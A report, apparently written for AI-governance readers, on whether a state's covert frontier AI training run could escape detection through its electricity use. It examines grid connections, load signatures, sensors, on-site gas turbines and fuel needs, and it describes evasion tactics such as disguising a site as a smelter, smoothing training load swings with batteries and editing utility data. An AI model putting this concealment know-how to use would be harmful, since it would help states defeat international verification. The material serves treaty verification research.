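# Whether the power supply of a covert AI training run can escape detection

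## What a covert training run needs in power, and who could notice

A covert training run is a state's attempt to train a frontier AI model, one among the most capable, in breach of an international limit on computing, without being noticed before the model is finished. No such limit is in force, but researchers have drafted several since 2023, and every draft depends on the parties being able to catch each other cheating. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. At the scales considered here, the chips and the equipment around them draw tens to thousands of megawatts (MW, a million watts), nearly all of which becomes heat. A state in a hurry could get that much power mainly from the public grid, gas turbines at the site, or the supply of an existing factory.

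A state could also attempt an open breakout, breaking the limit without hiding it and racing to finish before others respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Under the treaty, states would gather their AI chips into declared buildings, partly to make breakout harder, because other parties can watch a few large sites more easily and disable them if they must. An open breakout needs a lot of electricity quickly, while a covert run needs the electricity and an innocent explanation for it.

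### Why power matters when the chips are already there

A handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so a treaty body could plausibly track new ones from the factory. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but still leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China.

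A state with a hidden stockpile of that kind has evaded chip tracking before the treaty starts. But it needs power around the clock to run the chips. A 100 MW site uses 240 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. The state can store chips for years, but it has to generate that much electricity more or less as the chips consume it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nonetheless recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. They expect covert sites to be hard to find, and they note that many small sites could do the job of a large one through distributed training, in which separate sites train one model over a network. These are good reasons not to rely on power alone. But chip tracking is less useful for chips that went missing before anyone was counting, and the power supply is one of the few things left to monitor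 in those cases.

### From megawatts to operations

Two formulas connect the size of a site to the model it could train.

Facility power = number of chips × power per chip with its server × cooling overhead

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Facility power is all the power a site draws for chips, servers, networking and cooling, plus losses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. An H100 draws about 1.4 kW including its server, networking and cooling (for instance, 1.25 kW for the chip and server, times 1.12 for cooling). It performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that.

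A 10 MW site can power about 7,000 chips at 1.4 kW each. Together they perform 7,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 2.8×10^18, operations a second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 2.4×10^25 operations. The figures for the other two reference sites scale up from these.

| Facility power | H100s | Electricity used in 100 days | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | about 7,000 | 24 GWh | 2.4×10^25 |
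| 100 MW | about 70,000 | 240 GWh | 2.4×10^26 |
| 1,000 MW | about 700,000 | 2,400 GWh | 2.4×10^27 |

The largest site would need most of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster built from missing chips could not be much larger.

Published estimates of power per chip fall on both sides of 1.4 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, or 1 kW each, and Scher and Thiergart's figure works out at 1.3 kW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s need about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network, which is 1.5 kW each before cooling. The power used for cooling varies more. Teague and colleagues report that cooling has historically taken 25 to 40% of the electricity in air-cooled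 data centers on land, compared with 3% in an experimental Microsoft capsule on the seabed. Adding air cooling in that historical range to their 1.5 kW gives 2 to 2.5 kW per chip, which would reduce the chip counts in the table by 30 to 45%.

The speed figure is solid because *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt, defines the H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The share of peak speed achieved in training is less certain. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, along with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Together, these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, would multiply the table's last column by 2.5. Breakdowns would lower it. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three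 hours.

The results could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, which matters less when the sites differ by a factor of ten. The table also systematically understates what a site full of newer chips would do, and by a considerable amount, because performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year by Scher and Thiergart's estimate.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations, and that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. The 100 MW site would perform half as many operations as Grok 4 required in 100 days. A model one year further along that trend would need all the computing the 1,000 MW site could do in the same period.

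### The limits on offer

The idea of a treaty cap goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft with a "Moratorium Threshold" above which states agree not to develop AI systems. Later proposals set numerical limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate four that include an outright ban on training above some size, with the limit at 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two.

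Scher and colleagues propose the lowest threshold for a ban, and would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps both numbers. The ban threshold is slightly below the 3×10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI's staff chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes. Scher and colleagues add that better algorithms keep reducing the amount. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests the highest training limit, 10^27 operations, with registration above 10^25, and a separate limit of 10^20 operations a second for running a finished system.

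The compute limit determines how small a site a monitor has to be able to find. On the inputs above, a 100-day run that just reaches 10^27 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100s and 400 MW. At 10^25 FLOP it takes 2,900 chips and 4 MW, and at 10^24 it takes 290 chips and 0.4 MW, which is an ordinary load for a commercial building. All three reference sites exceed the two lower limits within 100 days, but only the largest exceeds 10^27. A stricter limit covers more of the dangerous models, but it also requires the monitor to find smaller sites, and the chance of detection falls steeply as sites get smaller.

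### Who can see what

The state's own electricity utility and its regulators have the best view of a covert training run's power use. The utility builds the site's connection, reads its meter and can record its load shape (how its power draw varies over seconds, hours and seasons). Koopmanschap and Barten describe the typical load of a computing site as high, continuous and flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others. A 10 MW load with this flat pattern is easy to see in a utility's records. But the utility is also the observer that a government can most easily silence. A state running a covert program can order it to keep quiet or to give foreigners edited data, so Koopmanschap and Barten class power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation.

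Foreign intelligence services do not need that cooperation. They rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used without the watched state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds customs records, financial transactions, insiders, and grid data obtained by espionage. A government can close its airspace to foreign aircraft but has no comparable way to keep out satellites, so it can only try to disguise the site. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the disguise would be a second violation, on top of the training run itself. The draft borrows from Cold War arms control a promise by the parties not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment against them.

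*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that third parties have trouble checking intelligence findings, because a service that shows its evidence may expose how it got it. Commercial satellite images help here because anyone can buy and publish them, and the best show details smaller than a meter. Wasil and colleagues mention that the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used such images to show new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Epoch AI publishes images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that show rows of cooling equipment around the halls. By combining imagery with permits and company documents, Epoch has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites, which nobody was trying to hide.

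Workers and local residents could also notice a covert site. About 3,000 workers were on site at Abilene in July 2025, and a covert site of that size would also need electricians, drivers and suppliers, some of whom would talk. Wasil and colleagues count contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers. Residents hear turbines and see new power lines, and a journalist can combine their reports with public records. It is doubtful how much of this reporting would still happen in a police state. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government could physically stop employees from contacting a verifying body. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a partial remedy, and the draft by Scher and colleagues offers asylum to informants and their families.

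Treaty inspectors see the most once they are inside a site, but they see the least beforehand, so someone else has to tell them where to go. Their main tool against an undeclared site is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours of the request, let officials search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, and allow up to 20 such visits a year in each country.

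### Noticing, identifying, proving

Evidence about power does three different jobs, and it does them with decreasing reliability.

The easiest thing to notice is that a large load exists. A transmission line, a substation or a heat source can be enough to reveal it. But as Koopmanschap and Barten write, "load magnitude alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific". They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing up to 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night.

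Identifying the load as AI computing takes a second kind of evidence. From outside, the most promising sign is more cooling equipment than a building of that size usually has. A 10 MW hall may cover only 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods such as interviews, whistleblowers and devices attached to the chips. Someone inside the building would be unlikely to mistake the racks of servers for anything else.

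Proving a breach can be harder still, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who is using the computing in a finished data center, let alone for what. A site's energy use gives a rough upper bound on the computing it has done. With the inputs used here, one kilowatt-hour powers about 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^24 operations needs about 1 GWh and a run of 10^27 about 1,000 GWh. If a site with H100s has used too little energy for a run above the limit, it cannot have done one unless it ran more efficiently than assumed. Higher energy use does not prove a breach, because the site may have been running existing models for customers. Wasil and colleagues expect such estimates of computing from energy use to catch only large violations.

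What an accuser must prove depends on how the treaty defines the offence. If it only caps training, the accuser has to show what the chips computed. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by also banning any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, so finding an undeclared hall of 7,000 chips is enough to prove a violation, whatever the chips were used for. This design seems stronger for a monitor relying on power data, which can help locate a building but can't reveal what software runs inside.

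Inspectors still have to arrive in time and be allowed in. A 10 MW site passes 10^24 operations in about four days, and the draft treaty gives an accused state five days just to explain itself, so under the lowest limit a useful warning has to come while the site is being built. The draft also requires challenge inspections to be approved by consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Whether other governments would act on a refusal probably depends on how much they had already learned from the power evidence.

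## Drawing power from the grid

A site that draws its power from the public grid needs no fuel deliveries or generators of its own, but the utility has to approve, build and maintain its connection. The utility's engineers therefore learn of the site before almost anyone else outside the program, often years before the chips arrive.

### What the utility learns, and when

A new customer asks the utility for a connection, giving the location, the amount of power and the date. Engineers then simulate the local grid with the new load added. This connection study shows which lines or transformers would overload and whether the voltage would stay steady.

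Data centers have made these studies more demanding. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the continent's power grids, issued its most serious kind of alert about such facilities. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists the data planners should collect, including the highest and lowest demand in each season, the share of power that goes to computers rather than cooling, how fast demand can rise or fall, and any on-site generation. Planners should also ask what the facility is for, with AI training among the possible answers. They should review the connection again if the owner converts the facility to another use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

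An operator hiding a training run would lie about the site's purpose. The electrical figures it gives the utility are harder to falsify, because the utility designs its protective equipment around them and should check them against the finished site.

None of this is compulsory yet, and utilities face no penalty for ignoring the alert. In an earlier survey, NERC found that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. The *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date for NERC's board to adopt a binding standard. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, new standards could take effect in 2027 if federal regulators approve them.

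After the study, the utility builds the connection. A 10 MW site can often share an existing substation, where transformers step high voltage down for local use. A 100 MW site usually needs a substation largely to itself, and a 1,000 MW site needs several high-voltage lines. The equipment is sized to the load, so transformer makers, contractors and line crews all learn roughly how big the site is and would not believe that a 1,000 MW site was a 50 MW factory.

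Next the utility tests the connection. Where possible, NERC wants the utility to run the site at full load and at no load, with the computers installed, and to raise and lower the voltage by 10%. The utility should also warn the owners of nearby power stations, so by this point other companies know about the site. NERC wants a recorder at the site that logs its power continuously and captures disturbances in finer detail. An inspector would learn more from these recordings, which show changes that take only seconds, than from a monthly meter reading.

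Once the site is running, the grid's dispatchers see its demand in their control room. They have to match generation to consumption second by second, so they need the true figure even if the site is registered as a fertilizer plant. A sudden stop at a 1,000 MW site would disrupt the grid about as much as the failure of a large power station, so dispatchers would have to plan for it, but they could easily overlook a stop at a 10 MW site.

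American grid operators have also begun to list their largest customers centrally. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. Utilities must report big single-site customers to PJM's Large Load Registry, which starts on 12 October 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM's proposal sets the threshold at a peak demand of 50 MW within a one-mile radius, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* reports that PJM would track each customer's location, service area and any power supply of its own.

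NERC's draft rules would set a lower threshold, requiring sites of 20 MW or more to register if they connect at 60 kilovolts and contain over 1 MW of computing equipment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also generally counts a load as large above 20 MW. The 10 MW reference site would appear on none of these lists, although it is large enough to break the lowest proposed training limit. Grid operators set thresholds to keep the grid stable, so a treaty body that wanted to rely on their registries would have to ask for a much lower one.

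### How long a connection takes

Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that connecting a new data center to the grid in the United States can take more than five years. They cite estimates of four to seven years in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and an average of four years in Europe. Some British projects have target dates in the mid-2030s. Much of the delay comes from waiting for equipment and construction. Lead times for transformers and transmission cables have nearly doubled since 2021, and new transmission infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to build.

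Regulators are trying to speed this up. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes their six different sets of proposals. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM proposed to study new loads and new power stations together in a single one-year review. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM says this should be twice as fast as its current process, but it expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027. Those applicants would get their results around the end of 2028 at the earliest, with any construction still to come. In Texas, the grid operator has to audit hundreds of data center proposals before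 it can resume connecting large loads, Walton (2026) reported in August, and about 300 of the projects in its queue are 75 MW or larger.

A government could move its own project to the front of any of these queues. That would save the wait for a study, but the project would still need the transformers and lines. The government could get those sooner by taking equipment meant for other customers, but those customers would notice.

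Comparable figures for China are scarce. State-owned companies run almost the whole Chinese grid, and the government can tell them which site to connect first. They also build lines and substations much faster than American utilities. A reasonable guess is that a grid connection takes a few months for a 10 MW site next to a substation with spare capacity, and one to two years for a 1,000 MW site that needs new lines. This guess is based on how long the physical work takes and could easily be off by a factor of two. If it is roughly right, waiting for a connection would delay a Chinese covert run much less than an American one, and foreign monitors would have less time to notice the construction.

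### Looking for missing electricity

Some hidden sites take power without appearing in the utility's books at all. An energy balance is the standard way to find them:

Unexplained electricity = electricity supplied − metered use − expected losses

Some of the electricity supplied to a grid is lost, mostly as heat from wires and transformers. Subtracting these losses and all metered use from the supply never gives exactly zero, because meters are slightly inaccurate and engineers can only estimate the losses. A hidden load stands out only if it is larger than those errors.

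The method does not work for a whole country. A 1,000 MW site that runs for a year uses 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 TWh. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so the site's share is about 0.1%. If grid losses are around 5%, or 500 TWh, then a 2% error in the estimate of those losses would be 10 TWh, which is more than the site uses.

The same site would dominate the load on its substation. The table compares the power draw of the three reference sites with China's total use and with the load on a substation whose other customers draw 200 MW on average.

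| Facility power | Electricity used in a year | Share of China's use | Share of the substation's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.09 TWh | 0.0009% | 5% |
| 100 MW | 0.9 TWh | 0.009% | 33% |
| 1,000 MW | 8.76 TWh | 0.09% | 83% |

The smallest hidden load that a balance can reveal is roughly its percentage error times the supply. With an error of 1%, the balance for a substation that supplies 210 MW is uncertain by about 2 MW, so an unexplained 10 MW is easy to see. China's average demand is about 1.1 million MW, so a national balance with the same error could miss more than eleven sites of 1,000 MW. To find a 10 MW site, an auditor would have to divide the grid into areas that use well under 1,000 MW each and get honest readings from all of them.

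Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent for working with national figures. Economists compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. That is a much coarser test, because if electricity use tracked economic output, an exaggeration of one percentage point would correspond to about 100 TWh, eleven times the yearly use of the largest reference site.

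A local energy balance also has a serious limitation, because it only reveals electricity that is missing from the books. Utilities use it to catch thieves who bypass the meter, including illegal cryptocurrency miners. A state can instead meter the site and record it as an aluminum smelter, so that no electricity is unaccounted for. The method is therefore better at detecting people who hide from their own government than at detecting a site the government itself is hiding.

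### Telling a data center from a smelter

Disguising a data center as another kind of site can still fail if its electricity demand doesn't follow the pattern expected of that site. Hourly meter data would quickly expose a data center disguised as an office block, but not one disguised as a smelter or a chip factory, where demand is just as steady.

The number of ordinary electricity customers that resemble a covert site grows quickly as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide draw at least 1 MW. At that size, large hospitals, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses also have a fairly constant load. A 100 kW computing site would not stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. Even above 10 MW there are many ordinary data centers. According to a Harvard-led estimate cited by The Vanguard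 USA, 403 large American data centers used about 82 TWh in a year, an average of 23 MW each.

Changes within seconds are more distinctive. In a synchronized training run, all the chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results and wait for each other. They draw less power while they wait, so the whole site's demand drops and recovers with each training step, typically every few seconds. The largest changes come when the whole run pauses or restarts. Meta's engineers described sudden changes of tens of megawatts from Llama 3-scale training. Under this report's assumptions, 16,384 H100s draw about 23 MW, so a change of that size would involve most of the cluster.

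Breakdowns make such stops frequent. At the failure rate per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 7,000 chips would stop about three times a day, and one on 70,000 chips about thirty times, unless the software kept the rest of the cluster running. Morstyn and colleagues also mention large, sudden variations in power draw when training on many chips starts or stops. An aluminum smelter's power draw does not normally vary like this. The draw of an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, can change by tens of megawatts within seconds, but it does so irregularly, whereas training steps repeat at a nearly constant rate.

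Grid operators have recorded much larger changes, although most of the well-documented ones have a different cause. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load dropped off the grid within seconds. On 22 July 2026, nearly 4,000 MW of data center load in northern Virginia disconnected without warning. PJM (2026) called it the third measurable event of this kind in two years. The data centers had switched to their own backup generators, which they can do whether they are training a model or hosting websites. NERC has also reviewed sudden drops at cryptocurrency mines. A sudden drop therefore suggests computing equipment but is weak evidence of AI training.

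The swings in demand from training would be better evidence, but operators can smooth them out. Batteries can supply power when demand peaks and recharge when it falls. Smoothing a 40 MW dip that lasts two seconds takes only 22 kWh of storage, less than most electric car batteries hold, although the equipment has to handle 40 MW. Software can also give the chips pointless calculations to do while they wait, which keeps demand level but wastes electricity.

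Legitimate operators also have good reasons to smooth their loads. FERC complained in June 2026 that PJM's rules set no limit on how fast a large load may change its demand. PJM has since proposed requiring data centers to also stay connected through ordinary grid disturbances. If rules like these spread, legitimate data centers will have smoother loads too, and monitors will lose one of their better clues.

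### Measuring without the utility's help

An overhead power line produces a magnetic field in proportion to the current it carries. Genscape, an American company, measured this field with sensors on land near transmission lines, which did not require the utilities' permission. It used the readings to estimate how much power the lines carried and sold the estimates to electricity traders.

Such a sensor has a short range. A 100 MW load on a 220-kilovolt line draws about 260 amperes in each of the three wires. The fields of the three wires largely cancel, and the remainder falls with the square of the distance. If the wires hang 7 meters apart, the field is about 250 nanotesla at 50 meters but only 2.5 nanotesla at 500 meters. Household wiring and appliances commonly produce tens of nanotesla, so in a built-up area the sensor would have to be within a few hundred meters of the line. A 10 MW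 load produces a field at least several times weaker.

If the line serves only the suspected site, the sensor can show the site's demand, including any fast swings, almost as well as the meter does. If the line also serves other places, the reading includes their demand too. Either way, someone has to get close to a site they already suspect. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise consider sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

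Frequency recorders work over much longer distances. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 50 cycles a second in China and 60 in the United States. The frequency rises slightly when a large load disappears, and anyone can record this from a wall socket. The University of Tennessee's network of recorders, FNET/GridEye, estimates where a disturbance began by comparing when it reached different places. In principle, a foreign embassy could record the frequency of the grid that supplies it.

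This method has low sensitivity. PJM registered a change in frequency on 22 July, when nearly 4,000 MW disappeared. A stop at a 100 MW site would be about one fortieth of that size, and a stop at a 10 MW site about one four-hundredth, on a grid where other loads and generators change all the time. A regular swing is easier to find than a single stop because an analyst can average the record over weeks. A 1,000 MW run whose power draw swung by hundreds of megawatts might be detectable this way if the operator did nothing to smooth it, but this is speculative, and most sites would be far too small.

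Household sensors are better at locating a disturbance. Ting Labs, formerly Whisker Labs, has a network of 1.4 million plug-in sensors designed to detect electrical fire hazards. On 22 July, they placed the center of the disturbance in northern Virginia and recorded its effects as far away as Chicago. When *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported this the same day, the cause was still unknown. PJM later attributed the event to data centers. The sensors had correctly located a sudden loss of several thousand megawatts, but in an area already known to be full of data centers.

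The company has also claimed to detect the effects of data centers in normal operation. Their power electronics can distort the smooth wave of the grid's voltage, and the company's sensors measure this distortion in people's homes. Bloomberg used the company's data to report in December 2024 that more than three-quarters of the most distorted readings in the United States came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. Utilities objected, and Commonwealth Edison, which serves Chicago, questioned the accuracy of the claims and the assumptions behind them.

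Appliances in the same house or street as a sensor can also distort the voltage. Data centers tend to be near cities, where there are many more appliances, so appliances may explain some of the correlation. Even if data centers cause most of the distortion, a circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometers, far too large an area to identify a particular building. A foreign company would also struggle to put as many sensors in Chinese homes.

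There seems to be no public case of line sensors, frequency recorders or household sensors identifying a training run. A sensor beside a dedicated line has the best chance, because it can record the swings in power use of a single site. Even then, the monitor would need a recording of a known training run for comparison, and would learn nothing if the operator had smoothed the load.

### When the state controls the data

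Editing the utility data that foreigners see takes a lot of work because the site's meter readings have to agree, hour by hour, with the supply to its substation, the flows on the lines and the output of the power stations. An inspector who could measure any one of these independently, for instance with a sealed meter at the substation, could check the others against it. The state could avoid this problem by keeping the electrical figures accurate and changing only the customer's name and purpose. The inspector would then know how much power the site uses but would need other evidence to find out why.

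Foreign intelligence services would learn the most from the dispatchers' own data. Dispatchers who worked from false figures would risk damaging equipment and causing blackouts, so someone at the utility has to keep accurate ones. A service with access to a province's control system could search remotely for large new loads that draw steady power. It would probably notice a 100 MW site, since few new customers are that large. A 10 MW site would be one of many candidates, and the service would need another reason to single it out.

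Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about power monitoring. If nobody is hiding the site, they expect monitoring to work at 100,000 H100-equivalents, to work partly at 10,000 and 1,000, and to fail at 100. If the operator is actively hiding the site, they expect it to work only partly at 100,000 and to fail at 10,000 and below. Their ratings seem right for data that a utility hands over voluntarily. They may be too low for an intelligence service that has secretly gained access to the control room, although outsiders can't know how often that happens.

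They still see a use for power data alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more electricity than its stated purpose would need. A foreign monitor without access to the utility usually needs the images first. A 1,000 MW site needs high-voltage lines and substations that are hard to miss, and their capacity gives a rough idea of the site's demand. At 100 MW, a sensor beside a dedicated line could confirm the size of the load if someone could get close enough. At 10 MW, there may be no dedicated line to measure, and evidence from the grid would add little unless an informant had already identified the building.

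## Running gas turbines on site

A covert site that makes its own electricity doesn't need a utility connection. It takes nothing from the grid, so dispatchers don't have to plan for it and an energy balance of the grid can't reveal it. But its operators need generators and a continuous supply of fuel, and they can't avoid releasing a lot of hot exhaust.

American AI companies now openly run gas turbines on site because they don't want to wait for a grid connection. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* surveyed 59 data centers that plan to generate about 90,000 MW on site. In mid-2026, only four were producing power, about 2,000 MW in total. Most of that belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

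### Weeks for a trailer, years for a large turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the expanding gas to spin a generator. Large modern power stations also use the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which raises their efficiency to about 60%. The steam equipment takes years to build, so on-site plants that must be built quickly leave it out and release the exhaust at around 500 °C.

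Trailer-mounted generators are the quickest to set up. According to Thomas, xAI brought the first mobile generators to its Memphis data center in June 2024 and had its first chips running in early September, about four months after work on the site began.

Records are better for xAI's second power plant, in Southaven, Mississippi. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists the type, capacity and arrival date of all 69 trailer-mounted turbines that an xAI subsidiary brought there. Eighteen turbines, rated at 405 MW in total, arrived between 1 and 29 August 2025. Another 42, rated at 1,200 MW in total, arrived in less than four months in 2026. So in one month, a company with money and no need to hide brought in turbines with four times the power of the 100 MW reference site.

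About half of the 69 turbines are General Electric (GE) TM2500s, which produce 20 to 30 MW each. Another 21 are 30 MW Mitsubishi FT8s, and 14 are smaller machines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company. The TM2500 and FT8 are aeroderivative turbines, meaning that their designs are based on aircraft engines. Aeroderivative turbines are light enough to move by road, and a crew can replace a worn engine quickly. According to IEEE Spectrum, ProEnergy, a Missouri company that converts old jet engines, can swap one within 72 hours.

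Trailers arrive this fast only if they are already built. Bobby Noble (2026) of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research organization, puts the wait for a new small turbine at 18 to 36 months and for a large one at more than five years. On average, a turbine ordered in early 2026 would start running in 2031. Customers worldwide ordered 846 turbines in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and prices rose by half in six months.

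| Equipment | Size of one unit | Makers | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbine, already built | 16 to 30 MW | GE, Mitsubishi, Solar Turbines | weeks |
| New small or aeroderivative turbine | up to about 50 MW | GE Vernova, Solar Turbines, ProEnergy (conversions) | 18 to 36 months |
| Large turbine | several hundred MW | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | over 5 years |
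| Gas piston engine | 0.5 to 5 MW | Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Generac | varies with stock |

Some buyers have done better than these averages. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, ordered ten aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024. It finished a ten-turbine, 360 MW plant at Abilene, Texas, in January 2026, although Thomas notes that the site also uses Solar Turbines machines. The shortage may ease. Latitude Media reports that Jefferies, an investment bank, forecasts growth of over 80% in the yearly supply of turbines and close substitutes by 2030. Marcellus Drilling News' *Gas Turbine Manufacturers Ramp Up to Meet Demand from Data Centers* adds that Jefferies expects waiting times to start falling in 2027. Orders haven't slowed yet, though. S&P Global counts 18,000 MW in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 51,000 MW in all of 2025. Its count is apparently narrower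 than Noble's.

A government doesn't have to wait for new turbines, because it can requisition small ones from oil companies, pipeline operators and navies, or convert engines from old aircraft. SlashGear's *xAI's Jet Engine-Powered Data Center Has Experts Raising The Alarm* cites a US government estimate that the engines stored at a single American air base could in theory supply 40,000 MW. But converting them is slow. ProEnergy has built 75 of its units since 2020, with another 52 in assembly or on order, according to IEEE Spectrum.

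China also makes small gas turbines, so foreign manufacturers' order books would not show all the turbines it has. It has less reason to use them to get power sooner, because grid connections there are probably much quicker than in Virginia. The main advantage of turbines for a covert program would be that the utility needn't know about it.

### Diesel engines and fuel cells

Most large data centers already have enough diesel generators to power them fully through a blackout, so a monitor can't infer anything from the presence of generators. Seeing them run day and night would be very informative, because backup generators normally run for only a few hours a month. TechSpot reports that developers now also use diesel generators as a stopgap while they wait for a grid connection. Manufacturers don't design standby models for months of continuous use, so a long training run would need frequent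 repairs or many spares.

Gas piston engines suit continuous service better than small turbines and burn less fuel. Thomas describes one order for 620 Jenbacher engines of 3 to 5 MW each. At that size, the 100 MW site would need 20 to 35 engines, and the 10 MW site two to four.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. They are quiet, waste less heat and emit almost no nitrogen oxides, so a monitor outside the fence would have less to detect. But Bloom Energy, an American company, supplies most of the fuel cells for projects of this kind, including a planned 2,450 MW in New Mexico. A foreign government could hardly buy 100 MW of them without Bloom noticing.

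### How much fuel a site burns

The fuel needed depends on a generator's heat rate, the fuel energy it burns per unit of electricity. American engineers measure that energy in British thermal units (Btu), and a million Btu is 293 kWh.

Daily fuel = facility power × 24 hours × heat rate

At a heat rate of 10 million Btu per MWh, the 100 MW site burns 24 billion Btu of fuel a day (100 MW × 24 hours × 10 million Btu per MWh). Pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, so the site needs about 23 million cubic feet a day. Diesel contains about 137,000 Btu per gallon, so running on diesel takes about 175,000 gallons a day, or about 20 tanker trucks carrying 9,000 gallons each.

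Trucks can also deliver liquefied natural gas (LNG), a common practice in China. A 10,000-gallon truckload becomes roughly 830,000 cubic feet of gas.

| Facility power | Gas per day | Diesel per day | Diesel trucks per day | LNG trucks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.3 million cubic feet | 17,500 gallons | 2 | 3 |
| 100 MW | 23 million cubic feet | 175,000 gallons | 20 | 28 |
| 1,000 MW | 230 million cubic feet | 1.75 million gallons | 195 | 280 |

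A heat rate of 10 million Btu per MWh is about right for small turbines. Manufacturers' figures can be lower because they usually leave out the energy that escapes as water vapor in the exhaust. Gas suppliers charge for that energy, which adds about 11%. A TM2500 with an advertised efficiency of 35% therefore burns about 10.8 million Btu of purchased gas per MWh. The best aeroderivative turbines need about 9.3 and gas piston engines slightly less than 9, while the American average for gas turbines without a steam stage is about 11. At heat rates of 9 to 11, the 100 MW site burns 21 to 25 million cubic feet of gas a day. Diesel piston engines need about 9, which would reduce the 20 trucks to 18.

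### Who sees the fuel

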